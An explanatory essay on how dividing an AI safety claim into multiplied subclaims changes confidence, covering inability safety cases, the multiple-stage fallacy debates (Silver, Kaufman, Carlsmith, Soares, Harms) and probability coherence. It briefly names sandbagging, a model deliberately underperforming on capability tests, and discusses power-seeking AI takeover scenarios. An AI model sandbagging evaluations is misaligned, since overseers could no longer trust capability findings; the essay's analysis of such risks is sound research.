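# How splitting or merging subclaims changes confidence in an AI safety claim

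## Inability arguments and how their parts are combined

A safety case sets out, claim by claim, the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry of 1965, and many other industries have since adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI models write them too. The developer makes the argument before a major decision such as a release, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides.

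A safety case for an AI model has many parts. To decide how far to trust its conclusion, a reader can judge the conclusion as a whole or give each part a probability and multiply the probabilities. The two methods can produce very different numbers from the same evidence, and people who work on AI risk disagree about which number to trust.

The dispute is easiest to follow in an inability argument, which concludes that a model is safe because it lacks the capability needed to cause the harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual form. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways of causing harm with the model. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are tests that any model able to carry out those plans should pass. The model must fail these tasks even after the developer trains it to pass them. The developer must also argue that this training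 brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will not gain the ability during use, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding harmful strategies. Clymer and colleagues expected the last point to be difficult, because no red team will think of everything.

They described three other kinds of argument besides inability. A control argument is that measures around the model prevent harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause harm but reliably does not. A deference argument is that credible AI advisers judge the model safe. They predicted that developers would start with inability arguments and move on to the others as models became more powerful.

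### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. The top claim, the conclusion of the whole argument, is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The researchers did not put a number on "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet reliably check a frontier model against a numerical risk threshold.

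The subclaims below the top claim are narrower claims that together are meant to establish it. Each division into subclaims also needs a side-claim, which is a claim that the division is sound, for example that the subclaims cover every case. The template is roughly as follows.

| Step | Subclaims | Side-claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From cyber risk to kinds of attack | The model would not help attackers with conventional attacks, even without safeguards; it poses no risk of novel attacks | Conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks |
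| From conventional attacks to risk models | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to a higher level of skill at attacking critical infrastructure; and so on for other attackers and targets | The developer has found the risk models that matter |
| From a risk model to proxy tasks | The model stays below a set score at discovering software flaws, and below another at exploiting them | The tasks and the pass marks are adequate |
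| From proxy tasks to test set-ups | The model stays below the pass mark in each set-up, such as automated runs or trials with human users | The set-ups fit the risk model |
| From a set-up to a result | The recorded score is below the pass mark | The evaluators drew out the model's full ability |

Conventional attacks resemble past ones, so a developer can list them and test for them. Each risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues want the developer to test at least the easiest combinations, but not necessarily all of them, because they reason that a model that cannot enable a simple attack is unlikely to enable a hard one.

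Nobody can write a test in advance for novel attacks, because they resemble nothing known. The template therefore relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. These measures are an odd fit for an inability argument, since how fast a developer responds is not evidence about what the model can do. Feakins and colleagues criticize the same part of the template for a different reason. They object that it offers evidence for the claim about novel attacks but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

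The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a secret string somewhere in a target system. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how a non-expert and a cybersecurity apprentice would score using only internet search. A low score proves little unless the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. They might not have put enough effort into prompts, tools and further training, which Goemans and colleagues call prosaic underelicitation, or the model might have deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. Another side-claim is that these are the only important causes of a misleadingly low score, which the template assumes without evidence.

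An assessor who follows one risk model and one test set-up to the bottom of the template passes 18 claims and side-claims below the top claim. An assessor could instead stop after the first division, with two subclaims and one side-claim. The template does not specify how finely to divide the claim. This is the granularity of the assessment, measured by the number of subclaims that receive their own probability.

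### Where developers still argue from inability

OpenAI no longer makes an inability argument for its leading models about cyberattacks, the domain of the template. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model in September, places GPT-6 Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI also retired its internal capture-the-flag test because models now score too high for it to be informative. In an announcement about the shift, OpenAI had said that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". In an inability argument, the developer has to show that the capability is absent, and at some point it can no longer do so. EconoTimes'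 *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the next two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are also at the Critical level.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic described classifiers that detect cyber use and hand the work to a weaker model, so the safety case is a control argument. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside record of Google's document, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyber but not the "critical capability level". The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that at this level a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections.

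In biology, OpenAI still makes an inability argument, but about a higher level of capability. It treats GPT-6 Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and applies safeguards for that risk. It argues that the model still cannot help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. As evidence, it reports that the model scored below the threshold on all four proxy tasks. For example, the model scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 at predicting which altered virus shells would package successfully, and 0.40 against 0.60 at predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein. The argument is weakest in its side-claims that the thresholds are well placed and that the tests show the model's full ability. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of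 14 outside experts. It also warns that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or longer runs might reveal more capability.

Anthropic similarly distinguishes known from novel weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In July it placed Claude Opus 5 below the same threshold. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on outside testing of a newer OpenAI model, describes mixed changes in biological capability relative to earlier models. These results give no sign of a sudden jump.

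The inability argument is starting to fail for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra below its High threshold on September 3, 2026. About eleven weeks later, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra at High, as EconoTimes reported, while GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below the threshold.

The AI Security Institute, which helped to write the cyber template, had expected something like this. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, its plain summary of the template, states that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. The institute also expected later safety cases to keep some inability claims. For instance, a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. So inability claims remain in use, but more and more of them concern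 models close to a threshold, where it matters most to give a degree of confidence rather than a simple yes or no.

### Confidence as a probability

Each claim in the cyber template is either established or not. Goemans and colleagues recognised that real developers would be more sure of some claims than others, and suggested giving each claim a probability and carrying the probabilities up through the structure. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) later tried this on a fragment of the template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

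Following the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, Barrett and colleagues treat confidence as a subjective probability, between 0 and 1, that describes how strongly an assessor believes a claim given the evidence. This can be confusing when the claim is itself about risk, so they offer an analogy. If a weather forecaster's past forecasts of sun were wrong one time in 20, the forecaster should be 95% confident in a forecast of sun for tomorrow. The 95% is a property of the forecasting process and the reasoning behind the forecast, not of the forecast itself. In the same way, 95% confidence in "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" means a 5% chance that the claim is false, not a 5% chance of a cyberattack.

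An assessor needs two kinds of probability to combine confidences. A subclaim's marginal probability is its probability without assuming the other subclaims are true. Its conditional probability is its probability assuming the earlier subclaims are true.

Take two claims about a cyber evaluation:

- A: the test tasks reflect real attacks.
- B: the evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

Suppose an assessor gives A and B marginal probabilities of 90% and 80%. Careful teams tend to both design good tasks and test thoroughly, so B is somewhat more likely if A is true. The conditional probability of B given A might be, say, 85%.

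Of 200 evaluations like this one, 180 would have good tasks, and 153 of those 180 (85%) would also have thorough testing. The other 20 would have poor tasks, and only 7 of them would have thorough testing. Testing would therefore be thorough in 160 of the 200, which matches the 80%. Both claims would be true in 153 of the 200, or 76.5%.

The chain rule gives the same answer directly. It states that the probability of several claims together is the first probability times each later one, conditional on those before it:

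P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765

The rule is exact and works for any number of claims. Assessors often use a shortcut, the product method, which multiplies the confidences of the subclaims as if they were independent. Here it gives 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. The shortcut is correct only if the truth of A makes no difference to the probability of B.

### Ninety per cent or 59 per cent

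Suppose a model has failed a set of hacking tests. An assessor who knows the team and has read its report is 90% confident in the claim "the evaluation would have revealed the capability".

A colleague then points out that the claim requires at least five things:

1. The tasks call on the same skills as a real attack.
2. The pass mark sits where the model would start to be useful to an attacker.
3. The test set-up resembles the way an attacker would use the model.
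4. The evaluators got the best out of the model.
5. The model did not hold back.

The assessor gives each of the five conditions 90%, and their product is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The assessor has run no new tests and learned nothing new about the model. With ten conditions at 90% each, the product would be 35%.

A board that would release the model at 90% might refuse at 59%, so it matters which number to believe. That depends partly on what the assessor meant. If each 90% was conditional on the earlier conditions holding, the chain rule makes 59% the probability that all five hold. The original claim cannot be more probable than that, so the assessor has contradicted the first estimate. If each 90% was marginal, 59% follows only if the conditions are also independent, which is doubtful because a careful team would tend to get several of them right together.

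Some people think the 59% is an artefact of the splitting. They see it as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, for making an outcome look unlikely by listing many stages and multiplying their probabilities. Others think 59% is closer to the truth, because the assessor who said 90% had not considered five separate ways of being wrong.

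## Forecasts made by multiplying stages

The argument over splitting claims began in August 2015, when Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Silver argued that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination for president: the early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying the six chances gives 1 in 64, or about 2%.

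By mid-March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures for the last two implied that he then had a 25% chance of winning the nomination. Bettors on prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and Trump won the nomination that summer.

### Yudkowsky's three charges

Yudkowsky used the forecast as his main example in a Facebook post on the multiple-stage fallacy, which he had previously called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events more likely than one of the events alone. People who know about this mistake may multiply stages to avoid it, and Yudkowsky raised three objections to doing so.

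The most important problem was that people multiply marginal probabilities where the chain rule calls for conditional ones. A forecaster estimating Trump's chances at the delegate stage should assume he has already beaten most of his rivals. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead pictured Trump as he was in August 2015. He added that knowing the rule is not enough, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when one happens.

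Yudkowsky also argued that people overlook alternative routes to an outcome. If the outcome can happen without one of the listed stages, the product is too low even when every number in it is right. He did not think this was much of a problem in Silver's case.

The remaining objection was that most people avoid extreme probabilities, so every stage they add lowers the product, and anyone who wants a low answer has a reason to add more. Yudkowsky calculated that the market price of 74% implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates, then an 80% chance that he would win the convention. Those figures would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read that people's 90% predictions often fail, but a forecaster who refused to use them could not have reached the right answer by multiplying stages. Yudkowsky advised giving up the method altogether.

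Each criticism needs its own test. Using marginal estimates misapplies an exact rule, and an assessor can check for this by asking what the forecaster assumed in making each estimate. Overlooking a route leaves the list of routes incomplete. In an inability argument, for instance, a model might lack the capability to cause harm even though the evaluators chose poor tasks, so multiplying the parts of the argument can understate the chance that the model is harmless. The claim that estimates are pulled towards the middle is about how people behave, so measuring the pull requires data on their judgements.

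### Other explanations of Silver's miss

Silver explained his mistake differently. As Morris reported in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (2016), he thought the biggest problem was that the early figures did not come from a statistical model. He and his colleagues had turned subjective odds into percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. They had no model because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and the data on it are patchy.

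In *Did data journalism lose*, the Princeton Election Consortium blamed bias, arguing that FiveThirtyEight had committed itself to the six stages while evidence against them was coming in. By January 2016, Trump had led for so long that the party's rules had begun to favour him, and by early February his nomination was almost inevitable.

Silver's own estimate in early January 2016 was 12 or 13%, according to Morris, which suggests that he did update, but slowly. Nobody had yet voted in Iowa or New Hampshire, so at least four stages remained. Four stages at 50% each would give about 6%. If Silver was still thinking in stages, he had raised the remaining ones to an average of about 60%.

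The gap between 25% and 74% is also an imperfect measure of his error. The 25% covered every scenario in which Trump got through four stages, including those in which he barely did, whereas by March the bettors could see how far ahead he was and which rivals were left. A low number was defensible at the start, as Yudkowsky accepted. With 17 major candidates, the average chance was about 6%.

### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

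Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics was to work. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed many things that could go wrong, given each a probability, and concluded that revival was unlikely. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

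Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his estimates had been conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of his cryonics company are plainly linked, so his figure for bankruptcy was the chance that the company would fail if society survived. He admitted that it is hard to imagine several stages having succeeded and to work out everything that would follow, and he thought this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he had tried to do it when he considered whether running a revived person as a computer simulation would cost too much. He gave this a low probability because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

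He had left out alternative routes because he thought the only likely one was to scan the frozen brain and run it on a computer. He put the chance of physically reviving the body below 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect the tissue during freezing are toxic.

Kaufman partly conceded the point about the pull towards the middle. The first version of his cryonics model had so many categories labelled "other" that together they implied a 75% chance of failure for unlisted reasons. He corrected this in a later version, but Yudkowsky still saw it as a trick of unpacking, which means listing the parts of an event instead of describing it generally before asking for a probability. Kaufman denied that he had been looking for a low answer. He said he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided, before building the model, how high the probability would need to be for him to sign up.

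Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses often estimate how many people will buy a product by estimating the share who complete each step towards a purchase, and he thought these estimates did much better than a guess at the overall rate. That is plausible, but a business can count thousands of customers at every step, and its figures are automatically conditional because only customers who completed one step can reach the next. Kaufman had no such data for cryonics, since nobody can count how often frozen people get through the stages of revival.

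Finally, Kaufman noted that Yudkowsky had given only two examples, one of them Kaufman's own. Kaufman wanted to see many more, including both successes and failures, before anyone called the method a fallacy.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Five years later Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the method to AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would permanently take power from humanity and so cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He focused on what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

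The argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
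| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the result as about 5%, and would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that did not fit every premise. He had limited trust in the number. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and using high-end figures for the premises raised the product to about 40%.

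In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note on the change gives only the new total. Doubling the probability of the fifth premise from 40% to 80% would have been enough alone, and he had told a reviewer that he was thinking of revising that premise. He had come to suspect that worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage overlap more than he had allowed with worlds in which it takes over completely. If that was a reason for the increase, Carlsmith had made the error Yudkowsky described, conditioning too weakly, even though Carlsmith knew about the error and had written every premise in conditional form.

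He had expected the objection, and in the report he cited Yudkowsky's fallacy and listed three ways a long argument can mislead. People may treat the premises as less closely linked than they are, they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. He replied that an argument with very few premises "risks hiding conjunctiveness, too", meaning it can hide how many things the conclusion requires. He added that a bias in one method does not make another method better, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions.

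### The argument in three premises, and in reverse

As a partial check, Carlsmith restated the argument in an appendix with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 20% to the unsafe ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, slightly below the longer version's 5.1%. If the extra premises had been lowering the estimate, merging them should have raised it.

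The merged steps show no such rise either. The last three premises of the long version multiply to about 25%, and Carlsmith gave 20% to the single premise that replaced them. (The two do not match exactly, because the short version no longer assumes strong incentives.)

This is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference. Carlsmith wrote that he had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to keep his probabilities consistent. Someone who already believes the answer is 5% can easily find three numbers that multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith doubted that the exercise removed much bias.

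Carlsmith also restated the argument in terms of the probability that things go well. Humanity avoids this particular disaster if any one of the six premises is false, so he gave 35% to APS systems not becoming possible, 20% to there being no strong incentives if they do, and so on. The chance of avoiding the disaster came to about 95%. He wanted to correct for people who consider scepticism a virtue and therefore give a low probability to any claim. But each figure in this version is 100% minus the original figure, so the result could only have been about 95%.

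### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the reversed version missed the problem. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, they will give each one a probability near 50%, and an argument with n steps will come out near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. When any one of six steps is enough, the same habit pushes the total towards 63 in 64. Soares feared that the final number depended mostly on which side needed every step to be true.

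To correct for this, he also listed the requirements for survival. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be moderate might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. The product is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

Carlsmith answered that this works only if humanity needs all three, and that it surely has some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare or with a less competent research community. He was right, and the same point applies to his own estimate. Multiplying the probabilities of necessary conditions gives an upper bound on an outcome's probability, but the product is a lower bound if the conditions are jointly sufficient. Carlsmith's premises are sufficient for catastrophe, so his 5% is a minimum, as he said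 in the report. He doubted that the scenarios he left out made up more than half of the risk.

He also argued that claims differ in how many separate things they really require. Suppose someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Splitting that claim into stages rightly shows why it is so improbable. In other cases a hidden factor makes the stages succeed or fail together, and a good argument should include that factor explicitly. In Trump's case, the factor might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. A forecaster could have estimated how likely that was, and then how likely he was to win if it was true and if it was false. Soares agreed that some outcomes need many things to go right and others need only one, but he thought Carlsmith had put survival in the wrong group.

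Soares also compared his own estimates. He had given Carlsmith's three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that the six-premise version would come out lower, then gave its premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he was committing the fallacy too.

About half of the drop comes simply from an inconsistency in how he rated the difficulty of building safe systems, which he gave 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one. He was judging it on the same assumptions both times, because he gave the premise about incentives 100%. This difference alone takes the total from 77% to 73%. The rest of the drop comes from splitting the final premise, where he wrote 95% twice instead of once. He was working to the nearest 5%, so a single step of rounding could produce an effect of this size. The longer list may have nudged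 him towards the lower figure, but one attempt by someone who expected the result isn't enough to tell.

### What other reviewers did with the six premises

Reviewers of the report also gave their own probabilities for the same premises. Five sets of answers are below, in the order of Carlsmith's table, with each reviewer's overall estimate.

| Reviewer | Six premises | Product | Overall estimate |
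| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garfinkel | 30, 80, 15, 50, 30, 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Tarsney | 55, 80, 50, 40, 50, 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Levinstein | 75, 65, 65, 80, 50, 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65, 90, 75, 90, 80, 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77, 90, 75, 90, 95, 98% | 44% | 65% |

The products differ by a factor of about 100, although everyone used six stages. Another reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, reached 0.00002%. So a six-stage argument does not have to produce a number near 1 in 64. People who think the danger is great can assign high probabilities to the premises, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did. Each of them might still have given a higher figure if asked a single question. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was well above his product, and his review brought up the multiple-stage fallacy. The difference between his two figures could also reflect disasters that the premises don't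 cover.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, thought Carlsmith led people to low estimates by asking how a particular disaster might happen. Lifland preferred to ask how the world could reach a lasting state in which nobody deploys a dangerous system, which requires considering every company and government that might build one, now or later. Very high probabilities of failure may then be justified, but people avoid them because they sound overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that such a state was necessary, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI that works as intended. Lifland put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe of any kind, including those outside the six premises, at 35 to 40%.

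Carlsmith's forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) also drew comments on its method. Rob Bensinger, another of Yudkowsky's colleagues, pointed out that giving catastrophe a 5% chance means being 95% confident that it will not happen. That seemed far too confident to him, and he suspected the multiple-stage fallacy was the cause. Another commenter replied that the two possibilities are not symmetrical, because most events as specific as an AI takeover never happen. The same commenter thought that if a single cause would make several stages succeed, people should argue about that cause directly.

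Carlsmith expected critics to disagree with him about the premises, and thought few would accept his probabilities for them and object only to multiplying. The reviews mostly support this. Even Soares, who objected to the method, gave the three-premise version 77% where Carlsmith had given it 5%, so the number of premises cannot explain most of the difference between their estimates.

A commenter with forecasting experience defended splitting, writing that good forecasters often break a question into steps, although the longest chain the commenter could remember using had four. In geopolitics, people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and splitting lowers these estimates. For example, a tense incident makes war feel likely until the forecaster asks what would have to happen next and how often each step follows the one before. The commenter accepted that splitting can go wrong,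 and added that listing several routes to an outcome can have the opposite effect, making the outcome look too likely.

Yudkowsky had noticed the same downward shift and called it a fallacy. The shift improves a forecast only if the undivided estimate was too high, and the commenter's experience with geopolitical questions may not apply to AI.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

The dispute resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and named five ways in which humanity might escape:

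- People never build superintelligent AI agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes the AI safe enough without special effort (70%).
- If it does not, researchers find better methods in time (70%).
- If they do not, a near miss persuades people to shut the AI down (60%).
- If that fails too, the AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger thought that a risk of about one in fifty was appalling and that the world should do far more to reduce it.

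He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had not committed it, because he had conditioned each estimate on the failure of the earlier escapes. He accepted that people can commit the fallacy, but pointed out that they also make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply at all. He thought Silver's case was different from his own because Trump was likely to pass the remaining stages once he had passed three, whereas an AI that had escaped the first few safeguards might still fail to kill everyone.

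Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but thought that all three of Yudkowsky's charges applied. He argued that calling an estimate conditional does not make it conditional, and his clearest example was the two 70% figures. The blogger had counted things such as reading the AI's written reasoning for signs of scheming and training it in many environments as reasons why ordinary training would probably work. He then cited them again to argue that better methods would be found, although that stage assumes they have already failed.

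Harms suggested merging the two stages. A 70% chance of success, followed by another 70% chance if the first fails, gives a 91% chance that one of the two attempts succeeds. The estimated chance of catastrophe stays at 2.6%, but merging shows that the blogger was 91% confident that somebody would make superintelligent AI safe, which is harder to accept than either 70%. If the failure of ordinary training lowered the estimate for better methods from 70% to 30%, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 2.6% to 6%.

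Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. A safe AI could obey a malicious person, one hostile system among many safe ones could seize a decisive weapon, or humans could gradually lose influence as AI outcompeted them. The blogger had separately estimated the risk from misuse at 8%, compared with 2.6% for the disaster he had split into stages. So the 2.6% was not his estimate of all the danger from AI, and anyone who quoted it that way would be making the mistake Harms warned of.

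The blogger had remarked that taking an outside view of each step, which means estimating from how similar cases usually turn out, leaves considerable uncertainty. Harms imagined applying this method to survival. To get through a century with superintelligent AI, humanity has to survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing special about 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year is reasonable. But a 99% chance for each of 100 years multiplies out to about 37%, so this apparently cautious person has predicted a 63% chance of extinction. If the 99% applied to each month instead, surviving the century would be practically impossible.

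The estimates go wrong because they don't lower the risk for later years to reflect survival through earlier ones. If humanity had lived alongside superintelligent AI until 2092, people would have good reason to think that it was safe or well controlled, so the risk for 2093 should be much lower than the risk for 2026. Someone who believed that the risk was 1% each year, regardless of survival so far, would be right to conclude that the cumulative risk was 63%.

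This example splits a claim of safety, unlike Carlsmith's and the blogger's, which split claims of danger. An inability argument is also a claim of safety. If people who multiply stages tend to get numbers that are too low, they will underestimate both the risk of an AI takeover and how safe a tested model is. Critics who think Carlsmith's method makes people complacent should expect the same method to make a company's board too cautious about releasing a model.

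### One resolved forecast

Only Silver's forecast has a known outcome. Carlsmith's runs to 2070, the blogger's has no end date, and nobody has revived a cryonics patient. Trump's win counts against Silver's figure of 2%, because the win would have been ten times as likely if the right figure in August 2015 was 20%. It does not prove that Silver was wrong, since an event with a true chance of 2% still happens one time in 50.

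The outcome is much weaker evidence that splitting the forecast into stages caused the error. Someone who had judged Trump's chances as a whole and said 2% would have been just as wrong. Yudkowsky himself wrote that Trump surprised many people, most of whom presumably hadn't multiplied any probabilities. To blame the splitting, a critic would have to know what Silver would have said without it.

Yudkowsky also chose the example after the forecast had gone badly. FiveThirtyEight had compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two candidates from the previous election whose support had collapsed. Six stages at 50% would have given each of them a chance of about 2%, and nobody would have written an essay about those forecasts after both candidates lost.

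A fair test would need many forecasts made by multiplying stages, chosen before anyone knew their outcomes. Suppose forecasters had used this method to arrive at 2% for each of 100 unrelated events. About two of the events should happen if the method is sound, but about ten should happen if it turns 10% chances into 2% estimates. Kaufman asked for more examples in 2016, but the later exchanges over AI produced estimates whose outcomes are not yet known. Those estimates could not provide the test even if the outcome were known, because Carlsmith, his reviewers and the blogger were forecasting much the same event, which will count as only one result.

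## What probability theory says about splitting a claim

The rules of probability settle part of this dispute, regardless of how any forecast turns out. They determine how an estimate for a whole claim must relate to the estimates for its parts, and under those rules, how finely the claim is split does not change its probability.

An assessor is coherent if their probabilities obey three rules. No claim has a probability below 0, a claim that is true by logic alone has a probability of 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. These rules imply that logically equivalent claims have equal probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains. If "the evaluation would have revealed the capability" means exactly that five conditions hold, a coherent assessor gives the claim the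 same probability as all five conditions holding together.

### Sorting the same failures

Imagine 1,000 evaluations, of which 900 would have revealed a dangerous capability and 100 would have missed it. An analyst checks the five conditions from the earlier example in order and counts each of the 100 failures under the first condition it violates. The counts might look like this.

| Condition | Failures counted here | Evaluations left | Conditional probability |
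| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tasks call on the right skills | 30 | 970 | 970/1,000 = 97.0% |
| The pass mark is in the right place | 20 | 950 | 950/970 = 97.9% |
| The set-up is realistic | 10 | 940 | 940/950 = 98.9% |
| The evaluators got the best out of the model | 30 | 910 | 910/940 = 96.8% |
| The model did not hold back | 10 | 900 | 900/910 = 98.9% |

The last column lists the conditional probabilities used in the chain rule. When the analyst multiplies them, 970 cancels with 970, 950 with 950 and so on, which leaves 900/1,000, or 90%.

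If the analyst merges the first two conditions, the merged condition has a probability of 950/1,000 and the total is still 90%. Splitting the fourth condition into poor prompts and too little further training divides its 30 failures between the two, so the total remains 90%. Checking the conditions in another order changes the individual percentages but not the number of evaluations left at the end. Finer division sorts the same 100 failures into more groups without adding any.

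So when a real assessor's total falls from 90% to 59%, the assessor may have misjudged the parts or the whole, treated dependent parts as independent, or written a list that is not equivalent to the claim. The number of parts does not in itself cause the fall.

Coherence does not determine which estimates to change. The assessor could raise the probabilities of the five conditions to an average of about 97.9%, or lower the probability of the whole claim to 59% after noticing ways it could fail that the first estimate missed.

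Adding a claim to a safety case can look like splitting an existing one. Barrett and colleagues point out that under the product method, any uncertain claim that is added lowers the overall confidence, so a more thorough safety case tends to score lower. Often the extra claim only states something the argument already needed. A shorter case for the same system then relies on the same uncertain claim but leaves it out of the calculation, so a reviewer who compares the two scores will favour the developer who wrote less down.

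### Confidence that stops at 95%

Yudkowsky complains that people avoid extreme probabilities. As a simple case, suppose an assessor never goes above 95% for any subclaim, however good the evidence. The table shows the highest probability this assessor can reach for the whole claim by multiplying, and the probability each subclaim would need for the whole claim to reach 95%.

| Number of parts | Highest possible total | Needed for each part |
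| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 86% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 70% | 99.3% |
| 14 | 49% | 99.6% |
| 18 | 40% | 99.7% |

The first row matches an assessment of the cyber template that stops after the first division, and the last row matches one that follows a single branch to the bottom. With a ceiling of 95%, the best possible model with the best possible evidence gets 86% from the first assessment and 40% from the second.

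The ceiling also limits how many parts an argument can have and still reach the required confidence. If a board requires 90% confidence in the whole claim, an assessor who never goes above 95% on any part can approve arguments with at most two parts. A ceiling of 99% allows ten parts, and a ceiling of 99.9% allows 105.

Zack Davis, a blogger who writes about AI risk, describes a claim whose correct probability is 90%. Someone who wants the claim to look unlikely splits it into 24 parts, gives each part a probability of 95% and multiplies them as if they were independent, which gives 29%. For the product to be 90%, each part would need a probability of about 99.6%. A character in Davis's fictional dialogue takes the need for such a high figure as a sign that the parts are not independent and that the split was a bad one.

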